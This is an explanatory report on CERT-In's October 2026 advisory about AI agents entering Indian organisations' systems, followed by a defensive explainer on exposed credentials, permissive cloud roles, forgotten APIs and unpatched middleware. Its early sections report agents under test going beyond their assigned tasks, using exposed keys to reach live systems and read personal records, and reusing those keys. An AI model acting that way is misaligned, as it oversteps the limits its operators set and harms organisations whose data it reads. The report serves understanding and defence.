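# Exposed credentials and other weaknesses exploited by AI agents in CERT-In's October 2026 advisory

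## What did CERT-In report in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published an advisory about AI agents that had entered Indian organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out work on computers largely by itself. Some of these agents strayed into outside systems while AI companies were testing them, and criminals ran others to make money. CERT-In found that ordinary security lapses were behind both kinds of intrusion. The first lapse it listed was leaving passwords and keys where outsiders could read them.

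### CERT-In and its advisories

CERT-In is India's national agency for cyber incidents. It works under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with a mandate from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. According to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a background note from the Indian government's press office, it monitors threats, coordinates the response to attacks and provides forensic support to police investigations. The agency handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025.

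In 2025 CERT-In published 1,530 alerts and 390 vulnerability notes but only 65 advisories. A vulnerability note usually covers a flaw in one product. In an advisory, CERT-In describes a broader threat that it has seen or expects, rates its severity and recommends measures.

CERT-In's advisories carry less legal force than its binding directions, such as those of 28 April 2022, which among other things told organisations to report cyber incidents to it within six hours. *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a note from the Indian law firm JSA, summarises that rule and the powers behind it. An organisation that ignores an advisory still takes a risk. *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), from the law firm Khaitan & Co, notes that CERT-In has in the past required organisations to show that they were following the relevant advisories. Verma (2026),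 in *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk*, similarly argued that an advisory creates no liability directly but influences what may later count as reasonable security practice.

Khaitan & Co and Verma were both writing about an earlier advisory, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks" (CIAD-2026-0020), which CERT-In issued on 26 April 2026. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reported the main points. CERT-In warned that such models could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help. It wanted organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, and gave separate advice for small businesses and for individuals.

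The April advisory, which CERT-In rated "high", warned about what might happen. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, therefore classed it as a hazard, and its AI-generated entry, *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats*, records no specific incident. On 25 May CERT-In followed up with a 38-page blueprint on defending against AI-assisted exploitation, and by October it had incidents to report.

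### Agents, live systems, credentials and APIs

CERT-In's *Advisories*, the October advisory's own page, defined an AI agent as a software system that can autonomously plan work, issue commands, invoke tools and act on the internet over extended periods. Such a system is built around an AI model of the kind that powers chatbots. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This loop can run for hours without anyone monitoring it. Because the model picks the steps towards the operator's goal, an agent can go somewhere its operator never intended.

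A live system is one that an organisation uses in its work, such as the customer database its staff consult. The records in that database concern real people and real business, so an agent's mistakes there can do harm that they would not do in a copy filled with invented customers.

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of the right to enter, such as a password that a person types, or a key or token, which is a long string of characters that one program sends to another. The system generally checks nothing else about whoever presents it. If an organisation leaves a working key where outsiders can read it, the key is an exposed credential, and a stranger can use it to get in as easily as the organisation's own software can.

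An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. When a shopping app takes a payment, it typically sends a request to a payment company's API, along with a key that identifies the shop. Customers don't see this exchange, but many APIs can be reached from anywhere on the internet, and an agent that can write and send requests can use them without opening a web page.

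### The advisory of 15 October

CERT-In rated its October advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, "critical" and titled it "AI Agents as Attack Vectors". The subtitle covers two subjects: agents that got into systems without permission while companies were evaluating them, and attackers who turned open-source agent tools against Indian computer systems. The second refers to the criminal cases.

The incidents came to light in different ways. AI companies disclosed some of them voluntarily. CERT-In uncovered others itself, through forensic analysis of suspicious activity and through threat hunting, which means looking for signs of intruders before anyone has raised an alarm. The advisory's two categories of incident follow much the same line:

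- **Agents under test.** AI companies were running agents for research and evaluation. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks and gained unauthorised access to Indian systems.
- **Criminals using agent tools.** Attackers deliberately turned open-source agent tools, whose code anyone can download and alter, against Indian entities for financial gain.

The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI, makes the same division, which is based on human intent. The criminals meant to get into their victims' systems, while the AI companies, by CERT-In's account, had set their agents some other task. The difference matters less to an organisation that has left a key exposed, because the key works in either case.

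CERT-In then added that, across the categories, agents exploit weaknesses much faster than human intruders do, and that the weaknesses themselves are "conventional". It applied that word to all the agent-driven incidents it had recently observed, including the AI companies' tests as well as the crimes. A human intruder could have used the same openings.

### The disclosed test cases

CERT-In describes the agents under test in little more than a paragraph, and nearly everything the public knows about these cases comes from that description.

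CERT-In wrote that it had recently received "multiple voluntary disclosures" from AI companies. The companies reported that their models had got into live systems belonging to Indian organisations while connected to the real internet for research and evaluation.

The agents used their access to read business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In described no other use of the access in these cases. Many intruders do more, but reading the records is still a breach of confidentiality.

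The agents got in using credentials and connection settings (the details that tell a program where a database is and how to reach it). CERT-In listed three places where the agents found an opening: application configuration (the settings an application reads to run), public code repositories (online stores of code that anyone can browse), and permissive cloud service roles. A cloud role is a named set of permissions that determines what a user or program may do in a rented computing service, and a permissive role allows more than the work requires.

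CERT-In also reported that, in the disclosed incidents, agents worked out the same exposed credential again and reused it in separate operations. The credential must have stayed discoverable and valid between operations, which fits with nobody having noticed. The repetition also suggests that agents did not find the credential by chance, and other people's agents could presumably have found it too.

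CERT-In wrote that the agents' actions exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks, meaning that they went beyond a limit set by the AI company. It also called the access unauthorised, meaning that the organisation that owned the system had never agreed to it. An agent can stay within its task and still access a system without the owner's permission, for example if a company carelessly assigns it a task that requires entering another organisation's system. In the disclosed cases, the agents both exceeded their tasks and lacked the owners' permission.

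CERT-In said that "none" of the affected organisations in the disclosed cases had detected the access, and PTI reported the same. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) instead reports the agency as saying that "most" of the targeted companies had no idea of the breach, which would mean that a few may have noticed. In every disclosed case, the AI company discovered the access in an internal review and then disclosed it.

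The six-hour reporting rule could not have brought these cases to light, because an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not seen. CERT-In learned of them because the companies reviewed their agents' actions and chose to disclose these cases. There may be others, but nobody outside the companies can say how many, and the companies themselves know only what their reviews found.

*Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, described agents that "broke into" the systems, where CERT-In had written that they "reached" them. "Broke into" is a fair description of unauthorised entry, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the agents forced their way through defences, when CERT-In described openings that the organisations had left themselves.

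Reuters also called this India's first official account of its kind and reported it alongside incidents elsewhere. OpenAI had said in July that its models breached a start-up during testing, and it had apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website. Anthropic had disclosed at least four instances in 2026 of its models hacking external systems. These cases make the Indian disclosures easier to believe, since other agents had already breached systems during testing. They do not show which companies were behind the Indian cases. CERT-In named no company, and The Straits Times did not link OpenAI or Anthropic to the Indian organisations.

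### What CERT-In did not make public

*CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) has the fullest list of the details CERT-In withheld. CERT-In did not name the AI companies, their models, the affected organisations or their sectors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the account with the parties involved, and a hospital or bank cannot tell from it whether its sector was affected.

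CERT-In also did not say how many companies reported cases or how many organisations' systems the agents entered. It referred to "multiple" disclosures, which means at least two, but the wording would fit either a handful of incidents or a large number. CERT-In said only that the reports had come in recently, not when the agents entered the systems, so an organisation that wants to search its old access records does not know which period to check.

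It is also not known whether anyone copied or kept the data. This matters with an agent because it passes what it reads to its model, so the text of any record it opened would ordinarily be sent to the machines running the model. Some of that text could remain there in logs of the test. CERT-In may well know whether the companies kept or deleted this material, but it has not said.

The Hacker News also noted that CERT-In had not said whether the affected organisations have been told. This is perhaps the most worrying gap, given that the organisations detected nothing themselves. An organisation that was also not told would have no particular reason to replace the credential that let the agent in.

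CERT-In published no indicators of compromise for either category of incident. These are traces that help defenders recognise a particular intruder, such as the network addresses it came from or the files it left behind. Agencies often publish them so that other organisations can compare them with their own records. Without them, an organisation has no direct way to tell whether it was affected by these incidents, but it can still usefully check whether it has the same weaknesses.

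CERT-In did not name the criminal attackers or their tools. It also has not said whether their campaign is connected to a series of attacks on lenders and payment firms that it warned about six days earlier, on 9 October.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later official statement that names the parties, gives the number of cases or establishes what happened to the data. CERT-In's page for the advisory shows the original issue date and no revision date. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), a 16 November commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the disclosure as India's first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent rather than a human. Referring to a single disclosure is a simplification, because CERT-In had reported several, as well as a criminal campaign.

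## How do credentials become exposed, and why is that so serious?

Most applications depend on other systems and have to log in to them. A shop's website, for example, keeps its orders in a database, takes payments through a payment company and sends receipts through an email service. Nobody is there to type a password each time, so developers store the credentials where the software can read them. A credential becomes exposed when outsiders can read it there too.

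CERT-In found exposed credentials in source code, the history of public repositories, configuration files, client apps and public web pages, according to The Hacker News. They get there through ordinary work, often without the owner realising that others can see them.

### Why a working key is enough

An intruder with a working key doesn't have to find a software flaw and exploit it before the owner installs a fix, because the system lets in anyone who presents a valid key. Installing every security update doesn't prevent this, because the software has no fault to repair.

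Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, usually doesn't help either. A program running unattended can't enter a code from a phone, so most keys that programs use work without a second proof.

The damage an exposed key can do depends on the access its owner gave it, which can be extensive. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched 10 million websites for working keys and found 119 for GitHub, the largest host of code repositories. Together these keys gave access to 9,720 repositories, including 4,270 private ones. The number per key ranged from zero to 3,496. In one case, a key gave administrator access to all of a company's infrastructure code and to its payment services.

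A leaked key that gives access to a private repository can lead to others, because private repositories often contain more credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 32.2% of internal repositories have at least one credential written into them, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, thinks developers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to see their code.

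### Source code

The quickest way to make a program log in somewhere is to write the key into its code, which developers call hardcoding. Someone building a payment feature may paste in a key to test it, meaning to move the key later. Once the feature works, moving the key is a chore with no visible benefit, so the key may stay there. If the code repository is public, or later becomes public, anyone who views the code can read the key.

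AI coding assistants have added to the problem, at least for a time. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits (recorded sets of code changes) co-written with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 leaked a credential, compared with an average of 1.5% for all public commits. The gap had closed by December 2025, and a person still had to accept each change. AI help also lets people with little experience of handling keys build software, and they tend to choose ready-made services. Leaks of credentials for one such service, Supabase, which provides hosted databases and login systems, rose by 992% in a year.

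An organisation that searches only its own repositories can miss keys leaked in someone else's. Contractors hold credentials for several clients at once and may leak them in repositories those clients have never heard of. Employees also try out ideas in personal accounts that their employer can't see. GitGuardian found that developers associated with 13 consulting firms had leaked 1,834 credentials that it classed as critical or highly sensitive.

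### The history of public repositories

Developers who notice a key in their code usually delete it from the file, but that doesn't remove it from the project's history. Git, which most developers use to track changes, stores each saved version of a project as a commit. Deleting the key adds a new commit without it, but the earlier commits still contain it, and anyone who downloads the repository ordinarily gets those too.

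The file now looks clean, so the developer believes the problem is solved. A colleague who later makes the project public will probably check the current files, find nothing wrong and publish the old key with the project.

Git lets developers rewrite the chain, but doing so disrupts the work of everyone who has a copy. As *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) explains, Git computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and the commits before it, so changing an old commit changes the identifier of every later one.

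Rewriting a repository's history also doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, periodically copies repositories and keeps those copies even if the owner later rewrites the history. Rapaport and colleagues at Télécom Paris, who had French public funding, compared the archive's successive snapshots of 111 million repositories and found that commits had disappeared from 1.22 million of them, or about 1.1%. Some developers had rewritten the history to remove files of the kind that hold private keys or passwords, but the archive still had the earlier versions.

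The study undercounts these clean-ups because it missed any key that a developer added and removed between two visits. But it shows that cleaning the history is only a partial repair, since anyone with another copy of the repository can still use the key until the owner cancels it.

### Configuration files

A configuration file holds the settings a program needs to run in a particular place, such as which database to use and what password to send. Keeping these settings out of the code lets the same code run with different settings on a test machine and a live one. But it also gathers an application's credentials in one file, often in a form that anyone who opens it can read. A single line may contain a database's address, a user name and a password, which is everything a stranger needs to connect.

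These files often sit in the same folder as the code, so a developer who uploads the whole folder to a public repository publishes the settings too. An administrator may also copy one into a web server's public folder or leave it in a backup that anyone can open. The application keeps running normally, so nothing prompts the owner to check.

Official instructions sometimes include unsafe ways to store credentials. GitGuardian found setup guides with keys written straight into the example settings for connectors that link AI models to outside tools and data. In 2025 it found 24,008 different credentials in configuration files for these connectors on public GitHub, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked at the time.

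Developers also pack applications and their settings into container images, which are ready-to-run packages that teams copy from machine to machine. GitGuardian found thousands of image stores and privately run code servers that anyone on the internet could open without logging in. They contained 80,000 credentials, 10,000 of which still worked. Some owners later blocked public access, but in several cases the credentials remained valid, so anyone who had already copied them could keep using them.

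A leak from an unimportant system can become serious if the same credential opens an important one. In a 4 November update about attacks on financial firms, CERT-In said that attackers had exploited test systems open to the internet and reached live systems partly through credentials that the two shared (Goel, 2026, *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud*). An owner who considers the test system's settings harmless could easily overlook this risk.

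### Client apps

A client app is the part of a service that runs on the user's own device, such as a bank's phone app. If its developers put a key inside, everyone who installs the app gets a copy of the key. The phone must read the key to send it, so a determined user can read it too.

Disguising the key only delays an attacker, because the app must also contain whatever it needs to undo the disguise. The same applies to websites. About a third of the exposures Demir and colleagues found there were disguised with one of two standard encodings, which anyone can reverse, and the rest were in plain text.

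Developers can put a secret key in an app without noticing, partly because some keys do belong in apps. Payment companies commonly issue one key for public use, which identifies the shop, and a secret one for the shop's own servers. Both are long strings of characters, and an app that contains the secret one may well work, with the key never appearing on the screen. The secret key should stay on a server that the shop controls. The app sends its request to that server, which checks it and then contacts the payment company.

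After a company releases a corrected app, the key remains in copies that people have already installed. Cancelling the key makes it useless but may stop older versions from working until users update. A company with millions of customers may hesitate to cancel it, and the key stays usable in the meantime.

### Public web pages

When someone visits a web page, the browser downloads the programs that make the page interactive along with its text and pictures. Most of these programs are written in the language JavaScript, and a visitor can read them. Demir and colleagues found 84% of exposures in JavaScript files. Most of the others were in the page's own text or in data files that it loaded.

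Many of these keys were probably never in the source code that developers wrote, which may contain only a placeholder, such as the name of a setting. Before the site goes live, a build tool combines the scripts into a single file, called a bundle, and may replace the placeholder with the real key. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% were in such bundles. A company that searches its repository would find only the placeholder, even though its website sends the real key to every visitor. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a paper on keys in live web applications, describes the same cause.

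A website's owner may also have no part in the mistake. Many sites load scripts from other companies, for example for advertising or visitor statistics, and 16% of exposures came from such outside material. One company put a single key in a script its customers used, which accounted for 3,752 of the cases. The customers had no reason to inspect the script, and most could not have cancelled the key.

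Even owners who know about a key can misjudge how much access it gives. A developer of software for radio transmitters told the researchers that an exposed key could only read code that was already public. The developer then checked and found that the key had full access, including permission to change software that many drone and toy manufacturers use. The developer cancelled the key and found no sign of misuse.

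### Payment keys in plain text

The Hacker News reported that CERT-In also found payment API keys stored in plain text, so anyone who opened the file or database could read and use them. Depending on its permissions, a key may let its holder see transactions, issue refunds or send money.

CERT-In warned on 9 October that attackers had stolen API credentials from lenders and payment firms and used them to send transfer requests directly to the payment systems. The attackers did not need to trick a customer or an employee into approving a payment. The money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and pass on stolen funds.

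Had the stored keys been encrypted, someone who obtained only the file, the database or an old backup could not have used them without a separate decryption key. This works only if the decryption key is kept somewhere else, and people do store the two together. Encryption also protects less against an intruder who has taken over the payment program itself, because the program must decrypt the key whenever it makes a payment.

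A secrets store provides further protection by keeping an organisation's credentials in a separate, guarded service, which supplies each one to an approved program when the program needs it. The configuration file then contains only the credential's name, so a leak of the file does not expose the credential itself. The store can also record every request, and the owner can replace a credential in one place instead of searching for copies.

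The program still has to prove to the secrets store that it is entitled to access. If it does so with another permanent key in the same configuration file, that key can be exposed in the same way. Demir and colleagues found a publicly readable JavaScript file containing working cloud credentials for a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The credentials gave full control of several of the bank's cloud services, including its secrets store and the service that managed its encryption keys.

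GitGuardian therefore recommends moving, where possible, to short-lived credentials that a program receives when it needs them. A leaked copy then soon stops working, even if nobody notices the leak.

Protecting payment keys would not stop all payment fraud. CERT-In's *Abuse of Business Payment Workflows and Use of AI-Driven Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an advisory of 20 November, described attackers who altered the business records that determine who gets paid. The organisation's own systems then sent the money as normal, so protecting the keys would not have prevented the fraud.

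### How many credentials leak

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which monitors public activity on GitHub. It found 28.65 million new hardcoded credentials in 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Its software searches for the fixed formats that many services use for their keys, and uses machine learning to detect passwords and other credentials that have no fixed format.

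*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle keys, points out that such figures depend on what the software can detect, what counts as a secret and how the company treats duplicates. Finding a credential also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it.

GitGuardian's figures illustrate the first point. The paper quotes GitGuardian's earlier count for 2024, 23.8 million, but the company's newer chart gives about 21 million for the same year. GitGuardian had improved its filter for false alarms and rerun it on data back to 2021, which probably explains most of the difference. A vendor of detection software benefits from alarming numbers, so GitGuardian deserves credit for revising this one downwards. A correction of that size is also too small to account for the rise since 2021.

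Counts of keys on live websites are much smaller. According to *Secrets That Survive Everything*, the security company Intruder examined about 5 million web applications and reported roughly 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 types in December 2025. Intruder sells vulnerability scanning, so it has the same commercial interest in the problem as GitGuardian.

Demir and colleagues at Stanford, UC Davis and TU Delft used a stricter test. They searched a September 2025 archive of 10 million websites' fully loaded home pages for credentials to 14 services and found about 2 million candidates. They then checked the candidates with each service, using requests that changed nothing, and found that only 1,748 were valid.

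That is 0.09% of the candidates, but nearly all the rejected ones came from one very broad search pattern for GitHub keys, which also matched ordinary tracking codes. The low share therefore doesn't mean that almost all leaked keys are dead. For the payment company Stripe, whose keys have a distinctive format, 42% of the candidates worked.

The researchers call their total a lower bound. They detected 557 types of credential but checked only 14 services, and they looked only at each site's home page. The working keys appeared on 9,804 websites. The keys included 277 for Stripe and 134 for Razorpay, an Indian payment company.

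India accounts for 4.7% of all the web domains in the archive but 15.7% of those with exposed keys, a share second only to that of the United States. The study's choice of services may explain part of this, since Razorpay's customers are mostly Indian. The researchers also inferred each site's country from data about Chrome users, which is an imperfect guide to ownership. These figures don't identify the organisations in CERT-In's cases, but they suggest that an agent looking at Indian websites could find a working key fairly easily.

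### How long leaked credentials keep working

Leaks are more serious because owners often leave the exposed credentials active for years. GitGuardian retests a set of leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. The set covers only the types of credential that GitGuardian can test, and the company estimates that about 10% of valid credentials could do little harm.

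Demir and colleagues looked up their 1,748 keys in older copies of the same web pages and found that they had been public for 12 months on average. Some had been there for five years, which was as far back as the researchers looked. A search on a single date is more likely to find keys that stay up for a long time, so the average for all leaked keys may be shorter. But these keys were still public when the researchers found them, so their total exposure was longer than the study measured.

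The researchers then warned the owners by email. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the web pages fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting totals differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks.) Many owners had taken the key off the page but left it valid, although the researchers had suggested cancelling it.

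After nearly six months, 660 keys still worked. The number of exposures had risen back to 1,019, which the researchers attribute to owners accidentally publishing keys again. This could easily happen if someone deletes a key from the finished page without fixing the faulty build process. Some warnings may also have gone unread, since the researchers often had to send them to general addresses.

Many organisations leave exposed keys active because doing so causes no immediate problems. Replacing a key is rarely simple, GitGuardian explains, because teams have copied it into build systems, container images and other repositories, and shared it with suppliers. When GitGuardian analysed data from an attack on developers' computers, each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. If an organisation cancels a key without finding every copy, a system that still uses it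 may stop working.

CERT-In had already raised concerns about this delay in its May 2026 blueprint, which described the time that weak credentials and exposed services remain discoverable as a critical risk factor. Attackers had become faster at finding and exploiting weaknesses, so a month of exposure carried more risk than it used to.

### The same credential, used again

In the disclosed test cases, agents reused the same exposed credential in separate operations after "re-deriving" it, CERT-In's term for working it out again from the material that reveals it. An agent typically starts a new task with no memory of earlier ones, unless its operator has saved notes for it. It can still work out the same key if that material is still there.

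CERT-In did not explain how the agents reused the credential. Some may have had a saved copy, and others may have worked out the key again from the exposed file. If the owner takes down the file, no agent can work out the key from it again, but anyone who saved the key can still use it. If the AI company deletes its agent's notes, it removes that copy, but the next agent can still get the key from the file. Cancelling the key solves both problems because the system will then refuse it wherever it came from.

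A leaked key remains a risk until its owner cancels it, even when the first intruder meant no harm. If an AI company stops its test, deletes what its agent read and reports the incident to CERT-In, the key will still work for a criminal who finds it the next day.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, replaced several service credentials after OpenAI's models got into its live systems in July 2026. It confirmed that the intrusion had reached those credentials, as Kanchwala reported in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (2026). In June 2024, Hugging Face had disclosed unauthorised access to credentials that its users had stored with it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports that the company treated those credentials as potentially exposed and advised the users to replace them.

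## What other weaknesses did CERT-In name?

The rest of CERT-In's list covers openings that an intruder can use without a leaked key, and mistakes that make a leaked key more dangerous. The Hacker News gives the fullest version. Besides exposed credentials and payment keys in plain text, it has four items:

- cloud and backend-as-a-service roles that gave ordinary or anonymous users broad access to read and change data
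- old, unused and test APIs that anyone could still reach from the internet
- management interfaces exposed to the internet
- application middleware with missing security updates, weak credentials or no multi-factor authentication.

Other accounts agree but give less detail. The New Indian Express also lists exposed credentials first. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) says both the stray test agents and the criminals exploited "old and well-known security gaps". CERT-In's list covers all the recent incidents together, so it doesn't show that every weakness was involved in every incident.

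### Cloud roles

Cloud roles set permissions for programs as well as people. For example, a program that prints invoices needs a role that lets it read orders.

Roles often become too broad when someone is trying to get something working. For example, a developer connects a new program to the company's storage and gets a "permission denied" error. Large cloud providers have thousands of separate permissions, and finding the right one can take an afternoon, so the developer may instead assign a role that allows everything, which takes a minute and clears the error.

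The developer may intend to narrow the role later, but there is little pressure to do it because the program works fine with a role that is too broad, and people complain only when a role is so narrow that the program fails. After a year or two, the company may no longer know which permissions the program uses, and removing one could break something.

CERT-In named permissive cloud roles among the weaknesses in the disclosed test cases. It didn't explain how a role exposed credentials or connection settings, but most likely the role let too many people read the storage where an application kept its settings.

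Human intruders have long exploited broad roles. In 2019, one copied data about roughly 106 million customers and credit card applicants of the US bank Capital One. According to US prosecutors, the intruder had obtained credentials for a firewall role that could list and read the bank's stored files. A firewall filters network traffic, so it would not normally need to read credit card applications.

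### Backend-as-a-service roles

A backend-as-a-service is a rented database and login system that an app can contact directly. In an older design, the app sends requests to the company's own server, which checks each one before querying the database. A developer who rents the backend doesn't have to build that server, but has to write its checks as permission rules in the database service.

The app usually contains a key that identifies the project to the service. This key is meant to be public, and access rules determine what someone holding it can do. If the rules are too loose, a stranger can read the database without stealing a credential.

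Suppose a clinic has an app for booking appointments, and its developer has written these four rules:

| Rule | Who it applies to | Data | Read | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Opening hours | Yes | No |
| 2 | A logged-in patient | That patient's own appointments | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Clinic staff | All appointments and medical notes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Anyone (added for testing) | Everything | Yes | Yes |

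The first three rules are sensible. The developer added the fourth while building the app, to avoid logging in for every test, and forgot to remove it. Common database services of this kind allow a request if any one rule permits it. Rule 4 permits every request, so the other three no longer restrict anyone. A stranger can read, alter or delete all the medical notes without logging in.

The clinic probably won't notice the mistake, because the app requests only the data each screen needs. Patients see their own appointments and staff see the full list, just as they would without rule 4. To find the mistake, someone has to send the database a request that the app would never send.

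A less obvious mistake gives too much access to what CERT-In called ordinary users. Suppose the developer removes rule 4 but writes rule 2 as "a logged-in patient may read appointments", leaving out "that patient's own". Every patient can then read everyone else's appointments. If the app lets anyone create an account, as many do, a stranger can get the same access by signing up.

Permission to change data creates different risks from permission to read it. An outsider who can change a shop's database might lower a price or replace a supplier's bank details. The owner may then have to work out which records are still correct, and that can be harder than finding out who read them.

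Loose database rules were common among apps built with Lovable, a service that creates apps from written descriptions, before CERT-In reported the problem in India. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the software company Replit, examined 1,645 Lovable apps and found that missing or inadequate rules let outsiders get at data in 170 of them, about 10%. The apps used Supabase, the hosted database service whose leaked keys GitGuardian counted. Replit competes with Lovable, and the figure covers only one app builder's customers, so it is weak evidence about apps in general.

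These services also issue a more powerful key, intended for the owner's servers, that bypasses the rules. If a developer puts that key in the app by mistake, even perfect rules won't protect the data.

### Old, unused and test APIs

Companies often keep an old API running after building a better one because customers who haven't updated their apps still need it, and business partners whose software connects to it may too. They plan to shut the old one down when everyone has moved, but by then the people who built it may be working on something else.

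Old APIs are dangerous because they often still give access to current data. Suppose a shop's first API returns a customer's details to anyone who sends a customer number. To fix this, the shop builds a second API that first checks that the person asking is that customer. It moves its app to the new API but leaves the old one on. Both use the same live database, so anyone can still get a customer's current details through the old API without being checked.

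Developers often leave login checks out of test APIs because the checks slow down their work and the data is invented. The API becomes dangerous if someone later connects it to real data, perhaps to investigate a fault that occurs only with that data. It may also share a password with the live system, a weakness that CERT-In mentioned in its 4 November update on the attacks on financial firms.

An organisation can't easily protect an API it has forgotten, because the API is usually missing from the list of systems its security team tests. Even someone who finds it may hesitate to turn it off, since a month without requests doesn't prove that nobody needs it. A partner might use it only to prepare annual accounts.

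In September 2022, for example, an intruder obtained personal data about some 9.5 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecommunications company. According to Australia's communications regulator, which took Optus to court in 2024, a coding error had disabled the access checks at two of the company's web addresses in 2018. Optus found and fixed the error at its main address in 2021 but missed the second address, which had been dormant for some time and was no longer needed.

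The regulator said the attack did not take advanced skills. Optus had already understood and fixed this mistake, so better programming knowledge would not have helped it much by then. It needed to have kept a complete list of its APIs or turned off the one it wasn't using.

In 2019, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, included this kind of poor record-keeping in its first list of the ten main API risks. It kept the item in the 2023 revision.

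### Exposed management interfaces

A management interface is the page or command line that administrators use to run a system such as a server, database, firewall or backup system. Ordinary users don't need it, so a company can usually make it reachable only from its internal network.

Someone who gets into a management interface can control the system as well as access its data. Like an administrator, they can typically create accounts, change other people's passwords, turn off activity logs and install software. An intruder who creates a spare account can use it to return after the company has closed the original way in.

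Many interfaces are reachable from the internet because someone needed to use them remotely. An administrator at home may have to restart a server at night, or a supplier may ask for access to repair its product. Opening the interface to every internet address is the quickest way to let them in. Some products also accept connections from anywhere unless the buyer changes the settings.

An exposed interface is normally protected only by its login page, which the owner may consider safe enough. An intruder can get in if an administrator has chosen a weak password or the page itself has a flaw.

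In November 2024, the US security company Palo Alto Networks confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its firewalls' management page. Anyone who could reach the page could become an administrator without a password. The company said the risk was much lower for customers who had limited access to trusted internal addresses, as it had long recommended. The manufacturer was responsible for the flaw, but each customer's risk depended largely on whether they had already restricted access to the page.

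The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had already ordered civilian federal agencies in June 2023 to act within 14 days on any management interface found on the internet. They had to either take it off the internet or put a separate access control in front of it, even if it had no known flaw. This makes sense because nobody can predict which login page will turn out to be faulty.

### Unpatched middleware

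Middleware is software that sits between an application and the systems it depends on. It handles tasks common to many applications, such as receiving requests from browsers, passing messages between programs or managing database connections. For example, a bank's developers write the code that calculates interest and typically use ready-made middleware for those tasks.

Because so many organisations use the same middleware, a single flaw can affect thousands of them. The maker releases a corrected version, called a patch, which each organisation must install. Attackers also learn from the patch announcement that the older version has a flaw, so organisations that delay are more exposed than before.

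Organisations delay patching middleware partly because installing a patch can require shutting down a service that customers are using. A new version can also stop an old application from working, so careful organisations test it first. In other cases, the owner doesn't know the middleware is there because a supplier built it into a larger product.

An intruder who exploits a flaw in middleware can often do whatever the application can do. The application can read its own configuration file, including any credentials in it, and may also be able to read the customer database.

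The best-known example is the 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, which exposed data about roughly 147 million people. The intruders used a flaw in Apache Struts, a web application framework in this shared layer of software. A patch had been available since March, and the intruders got in during May. A US House of Representatives committee found that Equifax had told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours. They missed a system that handled customers' disputes, and a scan for vulnerable systems failed to find it.

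Equifax's deadline was nearly as strict as the 24 hours that CERT-In's April advisory set for critical flaws. A short deadline works only if the organisation knows everywhere the software is running, so poor records were as much of a problem at Equifax as at Optus.

### Weak passwords and missing second proofs

CERT-In also found middleware with weak credentials or without multi-factor authentication. Middleware often has its own administrator account, which may come with a default password printed in the manual. The person installing it may keep that password or choose an easy one, expecting that only colleagues will see the login page. The password stays the same if someone later exposes the page to the internet.

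The newsletter of NCIIPC (2024), the Indian agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, described a breach at the telecommunications company Orange Spain. An intruder got into the company's administrator account at RIPE, Europe's registry for internet addresses, where operators record information that helps direct traffic to their networks. The account's password was "ripeadmin". The intruder's interference disrupted nearly 50% of the company's internet traffic.

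The password was easy to guess, but according to NCIIPC, malware had taken it from an infected computer, so the intruder apparently didn't have to guess it. The malware would presumably have taken a long, random password just as easily. Multi-factor authentication would have offered better protection, and RIPE encouraged its account holders to enable it.

Some organisations leave multi-factor authentication off because older middleware doesn't support it. In others, several administrators share one account, so when a code goes to one person's phone, the rest can't log in. Giving each administrator a separate account solves this, but it means more accounts to manage.

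### How the weaknesses add up

A leaked key gives an outsider only the access its role allows. Suppose the clinic runs a program that texts patients the day before an appointment. The program needs to read the next day's names, phone numbers and times. If its role allows only that, an outsider with the key can see one day's appointments. If the developer gave the program the same role as the staff, a leaked key would be no harder to find, but the outsider could read and change every patient's medical notes.

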